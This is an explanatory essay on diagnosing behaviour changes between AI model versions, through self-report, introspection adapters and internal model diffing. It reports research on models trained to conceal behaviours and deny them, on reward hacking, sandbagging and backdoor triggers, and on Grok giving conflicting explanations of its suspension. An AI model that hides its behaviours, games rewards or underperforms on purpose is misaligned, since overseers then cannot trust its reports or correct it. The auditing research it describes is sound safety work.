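In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. According to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec.

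A model trained on explanations may give reasons that resemble the constitution without citing any rule. This resemblance is to be expected whether the reasons determine Claude's responses or Claude has only learnt to express them. The constitution describes intended behaviour, so its publication doesn't show that Claude's behaviour changed. A difference between Claude models from before and after January wouldn't show that the constitution caused the change, because successive models differ in other ways too. Showing that would require comparing models trained alike except for the document.

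### The Model Spec revision of October 2026

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five values that the document now follows, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The revision added guidance on using context such as past conversations, and on supporting people's ability to make their own choices. It also removed most of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

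Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines and the basic order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users are the same. But the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions moved from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override.

OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and has promised to share results from new training methods later, so it's unclear which behaviours, if any, changed because of the revision. Publishing a revised Spec doesn't change a model's weights, so a model trained under the old style guidance may keep the style it learnt. OpenAI's removal of that guidance from the Spec therefore isn't a clause test.

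A model's behaviour can also lead to a change in the rule. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, including things its models already do. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, the company may change the behaviour or the document. A model whose response matches a new rule may therefore have behaved that way before OpenAI wrote the rule.

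A compliance score also depends on which version of the policy is used for scoring. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec. OpenAI's newer models scored higher than its older ones, but the company notes that a small part of the gain comes from scoring older models against more recent policies. The effect could be much larger for the pharmacy, whose old version answered the ibuprofen question 90% of the time. If the new policy counts every such answer as a violation, the old version's compliance on that question is 10%, even though the old policy may have permitted many of those answers. To measure a change in behaviour, the pharmacy has to score both versions' responses against the same text.

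## Asking a model why it changed

On 11 August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Gizmodo (2025) reported that when users asked Grok why, it gave at least three incompatible answers. One was that it had made inappropriate posts that xAI had since removed, another that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, and a third that no suspension had taken place. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) lists further explanations from Grok, including technical bugs and answers that users had flagged as incorrect.

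Grok also wrote to an AFP reporter that a July update had "loosened my filters", making it respond bluntly on subjects like Gaza and triggering flags for hate speech. A manager would want this kind of explanation because it links a change in behaviour to an update. But X gave no official reason for the suspension. Musk called it "just a dumb error" and said that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

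One of Grok's answers may have been right, but a user who received only one of them couldn't have known whether it was. Asking the same question many times exposes guesswork if the answers conflict, but consistent answers may just be the same plausible guess repeated.

### What a deployed model has to go on

A model answers from its weights and the text it receives, which normally lack most of the information it would need to explain a change. It can't compare its responses with its predecessor's unless someone includes the predecessor's in the prompt. It doesn't have its training records either, and although training changes the weights, they contain no log of which examples or rewards had which effect.

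Usually no one tells the model about changes around it, either. The system prompt contains the current instructions but not earlier ones. Some changes don't appear in the text at all, such as X's decision to suspend an account or the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning.

Suppose the pharmacy asks its new version, "Why do you decline ibuprofen questions more often than you did last month?" The question already includes the fact that refusals have risen, so the model only has to supply a plausible reason. The pharmacy can check whether the model is doing this by asking the old version the same question, or by asking the new version why it declines less often. If the model explains these imaginary changes just as readily, its explanation of the real one is weak evidence of the cause.

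The pharmacy could supply the missing information by giving the new version the release notes, both policy texts and 200 old replies. The model might then give a good answer, perhaps identifying the liability clause as new. But another model or a person could do the same with those documents. The answer would be an analysis of the documents, and the pharmacy could check it against them.

Grok may have based its answer about the July update on public information, since its antisemitic posts that month had caused a widely reported scandal. In May 2025, Grok had raised the subject of "white genocide" in unrelated replies, and xAI blamed an unauthorised modification. AFP reports that when David Caswell, an AI expert, asked Grok who might have modified its system prompt, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. Grok probably relied on public information for that answer too, since a system prompt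 doesn't normally record who edited it.

If a model drew on its own weights or internal activity to answer, a different model with the same documents couldn't match its answer. The pharmacy might learn from such an answer what had changed, for example that the assistant now declines any question naming two medicines. The model might still be unable to explain why it changed, which would take more, such as identifying the training examples that taught it to decline.

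### Whether models can report on themselves

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe that behaviour, although their training never described it, an ability they call behavioural self-awareness. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Introspection Adapters* that this ability is unreliable without further training. When they questioned specially trained copies of three Qwen3 models, fewer than 10% of the answers correctly described what the copy had learnt, and the largest model did no better than the smallest.

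Plunkett and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can report how they weigh the factors in a decision. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models. Each model learnt to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Every option x had five attributes, such as noise and price, and every character had a random weight p_i for each attribute, between −100 and 100. The training examples favoured the option with the higher value of

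U(x) = Σ p_i × (x_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i)

where min_i and max_i are the ends of that attribute's range. The examples showed only the choices, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights, and compared its answers with the weights they had inferred from its choices. Because the weights were random, common sense about washing machines couldn't produce the right answer.

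Plunkett and colleagues found that models accurately reported the weights that guided their choices. Atkinson and colleagues found that this ability can appear long after the behaviour. At an early checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the intended weights and the model's choices was already 0.82, but the correlation between its stated weights and its choices was only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters also learnt to choose well, but their stated weights ended up negatively correlated with their choices. An update could therefore change a model's behaviour well before the model can describe the change, and some models may never describe it correctly.

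Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal sign of accurate reporting. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, with one in each pair leading to accurate reports and the other to inaccurate ones. They scored how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of scores were more alike in the add-ons that led to accurate reports (average similarity 0.34, compared with 0.08), which suggests that the accurate reports came partly from whatever produced the choices. The similarities overlapped between the two groups, so the measure can't show whether a particular model's reports are accurate.

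Knowing how much weight the model gives to noise helps to explain why it chose one washing machine over another, but it doesn't show how the model came to have that weight or whether an earlier version had a different one.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical that experiments so far have shown introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on something in its internal state that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second, it must represent its own states as such, just as some computer programs can obtain descriptions of their own data as well as use the data.

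Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the input, before the model had processed it, did as well as the model or better, so the model's success didn't show that it had access to its internal activity. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on a pattern of activity unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the more common label.

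In a second experiment, first run on Anthropic's Claude models, researchers added a concept directly to a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the internal activity alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had detected real injections, with few false alarms on ordinary trials, often reported an injection in these trials too. They still couldn't tell the two cases apart when "textual manipulation" was one of the possible answers. The models may have been reacting to anything unusual, whether or not someone had altered their internal activity.

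Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection, and they credit Plunkett's team with strong controls against guessing from the input. But they repeat that team's own caution that a model may be reporting stored knowledge about itself rather than observing its decisions as it makes them. The difference could matter even if the pharmacy only wants an accurate description, because an update might change how the assistant decides without changing what it has stored about itself.

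### Training a model to describe its change

Since untrained self-reports are unreliable, several teams have trained models to produce better ones. The usual method has four steps:

1. Choose hundreds or thousands of behaviours, and train a separate copy of one original model to show each of them.
2. Write a short description of what each copy learnt.
3. Train a single added module, called an adapter, that makes any of these copies give its own description when asked. The copies' own weights stay fixed during this step.
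4. Attach the adapter to copies it has never met, and check their answers.

The adapter is a small set of extra weights. It has to work with every copy, so it can't memorise one answer, and any differences between the answers have to come from the copies.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls its version Diff Interpretation Tuning. The researchers made 4,760 model copies, each trained to talk about a particular topic only if the user's message began with a secret code. One copy talked about the NBA after the words "Your SEP code is 432" but otherwise behaved normally. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100 by asking each what topic it had been trained on. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. With one small Qwen model, the average was 4.76 with the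 adapter and 1.21 without it. When another model instead guessed the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions, its guesses scored 1.38.

The adapter could name a topic that ordinary questions almost never revealed, but it couldn't identify the three-digit code that triggered that topic. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the code, and it got none of the 100 test copies right for any of the five models they tried. Picking digits at random would do about as well. They suggest that revealing what it can produce may be easier for a model than working backwards to the input that would produce it. The pharmacy would similarly learn that the assistant sometimes declines medicine questions, but not which ones.

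The adapters also failed outside the task they were trained on. One trained to recover the headline behind a set of news stories scored 4.22 on that task but only 1.22 on hidden topics, about the same as asking the copy directly. The topic adapter did equally badly on headlines. The adapter also has no access to the original model. It describes something about the copy, and we know this is a change only because of how the experiment was designed.

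### Naming behaviours without their cause

Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of behaviours. They trained their main adapter on about 600 copies in six categories, including harmless quirks, dangerous advice and behaviour that needed a trigger. They also added a DPO stage to discourage invented answers, using pairs of reports that a judge had scored for accuracy.

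The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattering the user or covertly promoting a country's interests. The models had also been trained not to confess to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter also produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

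A harder case was a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores responses during training. It had learnt dozens of odd behaviours that all exploited these biases. Over 100 questions, its answers with the adapter disclosed 16 of 52 such behaviours, while the unmodified model's answers disclosed two. Even with the adapter, its answers never stated that the aim of these behaviours was to get high scores.

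Something similar happened with nine models trained to answer encoded harmful requests. The adapter's answers showed that seven of the nine would comply with harmful requests, but never mentioned the codes. Shenoy and colleagues think this is because the codes' names appeared only in users' messages, so the models never learnt to write them.

False reports are a serious problem, because the adapter tends to attribute some of the behaviours it was trained on to models that have none of them. In one test, Shenoy and colleagues looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Two models that sandbagged reported it in 33% of their responses, but comparable models that didn't sandbag also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging.

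The reports also depend on what the adapter was trained on. When its training included copies with harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, correct reports on AuditBench fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that this training biased the reports towards harmless behaviour. If the pharmacy's developer trained an adapter mostly on copies that refuse too much, the reports might describe excessive refusal in every new version.

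A correct report can also describe something that didn't change. Shenoy and colleagues put each of two behaviours into the original model before copying it. The adapter hadn't been taught to report either behaviour, but it reported them in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was new to the copy. The pharmacy would therefore have to check whether its old version also showed any reported behaviour, for instance by measuring how often each version declines questions naming two medicines.

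The developer might not be able to use the method at all. It would have to train hundreds of copies of the old model before it could build the adapter. The adapter would work only on models made by training the old one further, so it would be useless if the developer had switched to an unrelated model.

### Side effects that nobody planned

In these experiments, the researchers chose each change in advance and trained it in deliberately. Real updates often have side effects. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, downloaded 213 modified models from a public website. Other people had trained these for all sorts of purposes, starting from either Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B. The team gave each model and its original 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and a judge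 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The shift for model i in category c was

Δe(i, c) = e_c(model i) − e_c(original)

where e_c is the average score in that category, so a positive shift means that the model had become riskier. The researchers trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same. They also designed a new adapter that receives the original model's contribution and the update's contribution separately at each layer. These are the percentages of correct answers for models that the adapters had not met in training:

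| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the commonest answer | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Ask the model directly | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Classifier reading internal activity | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| New adapter | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

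Asking the models directly was less accurate than choosing among the three answers at random, which would be right 33% of the time. The standard adapter beat the constant answer in only one column. The new adapter beat it in all four, by 1 to 8 points. However, only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set, so chance could account for some of that lead.

A method that always gives the same answer can score well on accuracy while never detecting the less common shifts, so Yoshida and colleagues also used a score that counts the three answers equally. On this score, both adapters beat the constant answer in every column, but the classifier always beat at least one of the adapters. The classifier is a simple program that reads the model's internal activity without the model writing anything. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these results don't show a clear practical advantage for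 self-report.

Unlike the classifier, however, an adapter can write a description. In a second task, the adapters wrote reports on how a model's responses had changed, and a judge compared them with reference reports based on the actual responses. Both adapters did better than direct questioning in every comparison, and the new one did best. These reports still describe only what changed. Because the reference reports came from comparing responses, the adapters' training didn't teach them to identify which part of a model's training had caused the shift.

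A developer who has both models can measure the shift directly, which is more reliable than asking the model. Yoshida and colleagues had to measure the shift for every model to create their training labels. They see self-report as a quick first check before a full evaluation.

### Reading the update with a separate model

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) question a separate model, the Reader, rather than the changed model. An update is a set of numbers to add to the original weights, so they temporarily add it to the Reader, which they have trained to describe such updates. The update fits because the Reader started as a copy of the same original model, Qwen3-14B. They then ask the Reader a general question that contains no clue to the topic, such as a request to summarise what has just changed.

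Chen and colleagues trained the Reader on 8,592 updates that each taught one fact and 8,592 that each taught one behaviour, after checking that each update had worked. To discourage the Reader from reporting changes that hadn't happened, a quarter of the training examples used either no update or random numbers, and the right response to these was that nothing meaningful had changed. The Reader soon learnt to respond this way in training, but that doesn't show how often it would report a false change when given an unfamiliar update that had taught the model nothing.

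The test used 100 new updates of each kind. The Reader described each update 100 times, and the researchers counted an update as a success if at least one description was complete and correct. By this lenient standard, it succeeded for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. A user who didn't already know the right answer couldn't pick it out of the 100 descriptions. These results aren't directly comparable with the 59% on AuditBench, because there an agent could investigate each model with other tools and had only ten guesses.

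The Reader did extract some information from the updates. Chen and colleagues compared the probability it gave to the correct description when they added the matching update with the probability when they added another update of the same kind. On average, the matching update made each token of the description about 13% more probable. This advantage was consistent, but usually too small for the Reader to write the description unaided.

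### Explanations that follow a drifting model

A model may keep changing after it is trained to explain itself. Suppose a developer records how the pharmacy's assistant responds in January, trains it to explain those responses, and then updates it in March. Its explanations might still describe the January version. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether explanations go out of date in this way.

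Researchers asked models questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" They determined the correct answer by removing the hint and seeing how the model's response changed. The tests covered hints in multiple-choice questions, moral judgements of people's stories told in the first or third person, and requests that the model might refuse depending on the user's stated role. Without special training, Qwen3-8B, the model they studied most, answered correctly only 14% to 18% of the time.

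The researchers recorded how the original model behaved and trained it on explanations of that behaviour. The training minimised

L = L_explain + λ × L_drift

where L_explain measures errors in the explanations, L_drift measures how far the model's ordinary responses have moved from the original's, and λ sets how strongly the training discourages such movement. The responses moved somewhat anyway. In some cases, therefore, the explanation that was right for the original model was wrong for the trained one.

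In those cases, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though it had trained only on explanations of its old behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this tendency to describe the new behaviour introspective coupling. To check that the new behaviour wasn't just easier to explain, they trained a second model to explain the first one's behaviour. The second model did worse than the first did at explaining itself.

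Coupling depends on the training. When λ was zero, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the changed one. One experiment varied how often the training explanations were right about the model's behaviour at that moment, and coupling appeared only when they were right at least 70% of the time. Training Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour also produced coupling, although the two models' correct explanations agreed in only 53% of cases. Guo and colleagues found some evidence against their account of when coupling occurs, and consider the account incomplete.

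In the experiments most relevant to version changes, Guo and colleagues combined explanation training with one of four other kinds of data: ordinary chatbot conversations, warm and empathetic replies that make models more likely to agree with users, general web text, or examples of direct refusals. Each changed the model's behaviour, and none came with explanations of the change. In all four cases, the model explained its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. It also did better than a model that had received only the explanation training. A developer might therefore be able to keep a model's explanations current without writing new ones for every update, though these experiments trained on the explanations and the other data together and didn't test an update made months later.

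Each model learnt to answer only one kind of question, in a fixed form, so it's unclear whether coupling would extend to open questions like "Why did you refuse?" The method also requires that removing the cue changes the response in some cases. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request, whatever the user's role, would just learn to answer that its response would stay the same.

The pharmacy could ask both versions a question of this kind, such as "If the customer hadn't mentioned a blood-pressure tablet, would you still decline?" Suppose both versions have had the training, and the old one says it would respond the same way while the new one says it would stop declining. The pharmacy could confirm this by deleting the tablet from the customer's question and counting refusals. It would then know that the assistant had become sensitive to the second medicine, but it couldn't tell from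 either version's answer whether the new model, the new prompt or the new policy caused the change.

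## Comparing the internals of two versions

A developer with both models' weights can examine their internals without relying on what either version writes about itself. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which make up the model's activity at that point. Researchers can record this activity in both versions, compare it, and alter it to see whether the response changes.

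Suppose the pharmacy's developer finds a feature, a recurring pattern in the model's internal activity, that is strong when a text describes a dangerous drug combination. If the feature is stronger in the new version, and weakening it lowers refusals from 80% to 40%, that is evidence that the drug interaction is a real cause. If weakening it has no effect, but weakening a feature for texts that name two medicines lowers refusals, the rationales were probably wrong. The developer might also find a cause that no rationale mentions, such as a feature for legal risk.

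### Same text or same weights

After a model update, researchers can give both models the same text, so any difference in activity comes from the weights. After a prompt update, the text differs but the weights are the same, so one set of features describes both versions, which makes the comparison easier. But every prompt edit changes the activity somewhat, even if it doesn't affect the response. The pharmacy should therefore compare activity at matching points, such as the last token of the customer's question, and check how much an irrelevant edit changes the activity there.

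*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the paper that defined a behavioural shift, reports a same-weights comparison on Steerling-8B. This model is designed to break its activity into named concepts. The researchers gave it 45 medical questions, with and without three example answers that confidently diagnosed the patient. With the examples, phrases such as "you most likely have" increased by 0.56 per response. The concepts whose contributions changed most included "Preventive medical strategies", but also "Lumbar spine health issues" and "Public sector governance strategies". It's hard to see how the last two would make a model overconfident, and the researchers didn't test whether changing any of these concepts changed the responses.

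The pharmacy could combine both kinds of comparison to study why the new policy raises refusals more in the new model than in the old one. If the policy strengthens the legal-risk feature equally in both models, the new model is probably no better at detecting the risk, but more likely to refuse because of it. If the policy strengthens the feature much more in the new model, the difference arises earlier, in how the model processes the policy.

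### Copying activity between models

In their main experiment, which concerned a model update, Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged prompt care. As a control, they trained another copy in the same way on correct advice. They then gave the models 150 medical prompts, 93 of which described emergencies, and used keywords to count the responses that recommended urgent care.

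The researchers used linear CKA to find where the models differed. For each layer, it measures how far prompts that produce similar activity in one model also do so in the other. The original and harmful models were alike in the early layers and diverged in the last three, most of all at layer 22 of 24. Paraphrased prompts and repeated training runs gave almost the same pattern.

A difference in activity may not affect the response, so the researchers tested layer 22 by activation patching, which means copying activity from one model into another while it writes. These are the shares of the 93 emergencies in which each model recommended urgent care:

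| Model | Unaltered | With layer 22 copied from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% | 10.8% (from the harmful model) |
| Trained on harmful advice | 10.8% | 22.6% (from the original) |
| Trained on correct advice | 36.6% | 28.0% (from the original) |

After the harmful training, 17 fewer of the 93 responses recommended urgent care, and copying the original model's activity into the harmful model restored 11 of those recommendations. That increase of 11.8 percentage points has an interval from 2.2 to 20.4, so the true restoration could be slight or complete. Copying the harmful model's activity into the original reproduced the whole fall. Copying layer 3 into the harmful model instead left the rate at 7.5%, with no significant recovery. Restoration was complete when measured by a language model's safety ratings from 1 to 5, which were 3.57 for the original, 1.97 for the harmful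 model and 3.73 for the patched model.

These results show that layer 22 carries the change, but not that the change begins there. By layer 22, the model has done nearly all its processing, so copying that layer brings in most of what the other model has computed. When the control received the original's activity, its rate also fell to about the original's, although this could be due to chance. The layer 3 result suggests that the important differences arise after layer 3, and copying each layer in turn would narrow down where.

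The researchers repeated the analysis on three models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, and linear CKA selected the last layer in all three. Copying the last layer is uninformative because it reproduces the other model's output, so they switched to a version of CKA that stops a few very large numbers from dominating. It selected layer 13 of 32 in a Llama model. In one Qwen model, copying the selected layer produced garbled text, so they used the layer with the next-lowest similarity. In the other Qwen model, the new measure also selected the last layer, so they used the third-to-last. Copying still brought the safety scores close to the original's in all three models, but choosing which layer to copy took some judgement.

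### Ten requirements for an explanation

Ciaperoni and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate ten requirements for explaining a change between versions:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | The same prompts, settings and features for both versions |
| Localisation | The layers or components where the relevant change lies |
| Contrastive relevance | Differences that go with the behavioural shift, not ones that persist when behaviour is stable |
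| Robustness | Similar findings with paraphrases and repeated training |
| Specificity | A control update, to rule out the effects of training in general |
| Causal verifiability | A hypothesis that an intervention could refute |
| Operability | Something a developer can adjust without much damage elsewhere |
| Onset localisation | The point in training at which the cause first appears |
| Traceability | Links from each claim to the data, prompts and models behind it |
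| Clarity | Plain wording that separates correlations from tested causes |

The experiment didn't include checkpoints from partway through training, so it doesn't show when the difference at layer 22 appeared.

Another of their tests shows why specificity matters. They added "but it's probably something serious" to emergency prompts given to several versions of a Llama model. The original recommended urgent care significantly more often with the added words, while a copy trained on harmful medical advice barely responded to them. A control copy trained on creative writing showed no significant increase either, so the loss of sensitivity may have come from further training of almost any kind rather than from the harmful advice in particular.

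The argument against explaining one model at a time also applies to rationales. Comparing the old version's rationale with the new version's provides a reference point, but it doesn't provide a control update or test whether the stated factor caused the response to change.

They consider the objection that measuring behaviour is enough, without explaining it. They reply that explanations help developers predict and prevent later shifts. Their experiment partly reversed a known shift but didn't predict a new one, so it supports a narrower claim.

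### One set of features for two models

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to study what a layer's activity represents, which copying the whole layer doesn't show. They then try to name the features they find. If they train a separate autoencoder on each model, they have to match up two lists of features. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list for both models.

For a text x, the crosscoder gives each feature j a single strength f_j(x). It then reconstructs each model's activity h as a weighted sum:

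h_old(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) × d_j,old + b_old

h_new(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) × d_j,new + b_new

where d_j is the direction that represents the feature in that model and b is a constant. If d_j,old has a length of zero, the feature plays no part in reconstructing the old model's activity, so it seems to be new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that that inference can be wrong. The original crosscoder is trained with a penalty on each active feature, equal to the feature's strength times the sum of its two lengths, to keep only a few features active at once. This penalty can make a shared feature look new in two ways.

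Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and contributes 3 units to the new model's activity and 1 to the old model's. For a true contribution s, training chooses the length w that minimises

(s − w)² + λw

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 2, the new model's length is 2 and the old model's is 0. The penalty has erased a feature that the old model did have.

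The crosscoder may also split a shared feature in two. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and a length of 3 in both models. One shared feature adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 3 + 3 = 6, so the penalty does not favor the shared one. If the crosscoder splits the feature, an analyst would see one feature disappear and another arrive, although nothing had changed.

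The proposed correction, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active across a batch of texts. It keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes small lengths towards zero, and a shared feature that is split in two counts twice towards the limit.

Minder and colleagues also devised a direct check of whether a supposedly new feature is specific to the new model. They find the multiple β of the feature's direction that best fits each model's activity. A ratio β_old / β_new near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the first example above, the ratio would be about a third, so the check would reveal the erased feature.

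The researchers compared a small Gemma model before and after it was trained as a chatbot. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features new, but most failed the check. With BatchTopK, most of the features labelled new passed. Several of those that passed concerned refusals, including one for requests for harmful instructions and another for remarks that stereotype a group. A developer could use such features to see which kind of refusal had become more common.

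The corrected crosscoder still can't distinguish a feature the model learnt in training from an old one that has become active in new situations. For example, the pharmacy's old model may already have had a feature for questions that name two medicines, and the update may only have connected it to refusing.

### Learning features from the difference

Crosscoders also tend to favour shared features, because each one helps to reconstruct two models at once. The same researchers describe a simpler alternative in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They subtract the old model's activity from the new model's and train a sparse autoencoder on what remains. In the notation of *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the input and the features are

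Δa = a_new − a_old

f = ReLU(W × Δa + b)

where W and b are learnt and ReLU turns negative values into zero. If the old activity is (3, 1) and the new activity is (3, 4), the autoencoder receives (0, 3). Whatever the models have in common cancels out, so the autoencoder can use all its features to describe the change.

To test how much of the change in behaviour each method captured, the team added each method's features to the old Gemma model's activity at one layer, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the next-token predictions moved towards the chat model's own. The crosscoder closed 60% of the gap and the difference autoencoder closed 88%. A much smaller difference autoencoder, with 2,304 features, closed 82%.

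Subtraction also discards a feature's starting value. A rise from 0 to 3 and a rise from 1 to 4 both give a difference of 3, so the autoencoder alone can't show whether the old model had the feature. A feature may also appear because the texts used for the comparison are new, rather than because the weights are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a staged method for separating these two causes. Researchers train an autoencoder on the old model, then train it further on the old model with new texts, on the new model with old texts, and finally on the new model with new texts.

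No method is clearly the best. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) modified the crosscoder to prioritize directions that change between the models. On ten models with known, narrow changes, the modified crosscoder beat methods based on ordinary sparse autoencoders and matched methods that used no sparse autoencoders. Kempf and colleagues likewise found that comparing responses did about as well as an autoencoder.

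Comparing internals can reveal what an update removed, which is hard to see in the new model alone. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The feature that weakened most, relative to control models, was linked to the persona of a helpful assistant. In the small medical model, eight of the 20 features that changed most had weakened, and someone who looked only at the new model's 20 strongest features would have missed all eight.

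### Models with different architectures

Subtracting one model's activity from the other's works only if the numbers represent roughly the same things in both, as they do when a developer makes one model by training the other further. If the pharmacy's provider switched to an unrelated model, the two lists of numbers might not even have the same length. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents a crosscoder for comparing unrelated models. Its title refers to the "diff" programs that show software engineers which lines of code have changed.

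The tool divides its features into three groups: those only model A can use, those only model B can use, and those they share. It reconstructs A from A's own features and the shared ones, and B from B's own and the shared ones. A feature in A's group therefore can't become shared during training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) first tested this on artificial data containing 102 concepts that belonged to only one model. The tool found more of these concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually raised more false alarms.

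On real models, it found several features that seemed to control behaviour:

| Model | Feature | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Strongly pro-government statements | Discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | No notable effect |
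| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses a sandwich recipe over copyright | Attempts song lyrics, mostly inventing them |

The tool also found a Communist Party feature in a DeepSeek model. The researchers tested the Qwen and Llama features at different strengths on 30 prompts. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

The copyright feature is the closest to the pharmacy's problem, because it concerns a refusal and the researchers hadn't known to look for it. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give the sandwich recipe and cited copyright. That reason was false of the recipe, but it matched the internal change that had caused the refusal.

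Most of the features that the tool assigned to a single model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the tool to find candidates, which researchers must then test. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs of the tool and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower features, such as one for Hong Kong's status, appeared in only two or three. When a feature is found in only one model, the other has no equivalent direction for the concept but may still have learned it. The tool also doesn't show whether a developer trained a behaviour in deliberately.

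Surprisingly, preliminary tests suggest that the tool can work poorly when the two models are closely related. It may therefore be more useful to a pharmacy that has changed providers than to one whose provider has trained the old model further.

### Amplifying the difference in outputs

Some effects of an update are too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* offers a way to make them more common. The method uses logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

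amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

where α sets how much to exaggerate the change. The software picks a token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant about their blood-pressure tablets, and the next word can only be "Keep" or "Stop", as in "Stop taking them". With α = 2, the calculation might be:

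| | Logit for "Keep" | Logit for "Stop" | Probability of "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8 | 0 | 0.03% |
| New model | 7 | 1 | 0.25% |
| Amplified | 7 + 2 × (7 − 8) = 5 | 1 + 2 × (1 − 0) = 3 | 11.9% |

Testers would see "Stop" about once in 400 responses from the new model, but about once in eight with amplification. Amplification would have had no effect if the old model had given the same logits as the new one, so the method brings out what changed between versions rather than everything that is rare.

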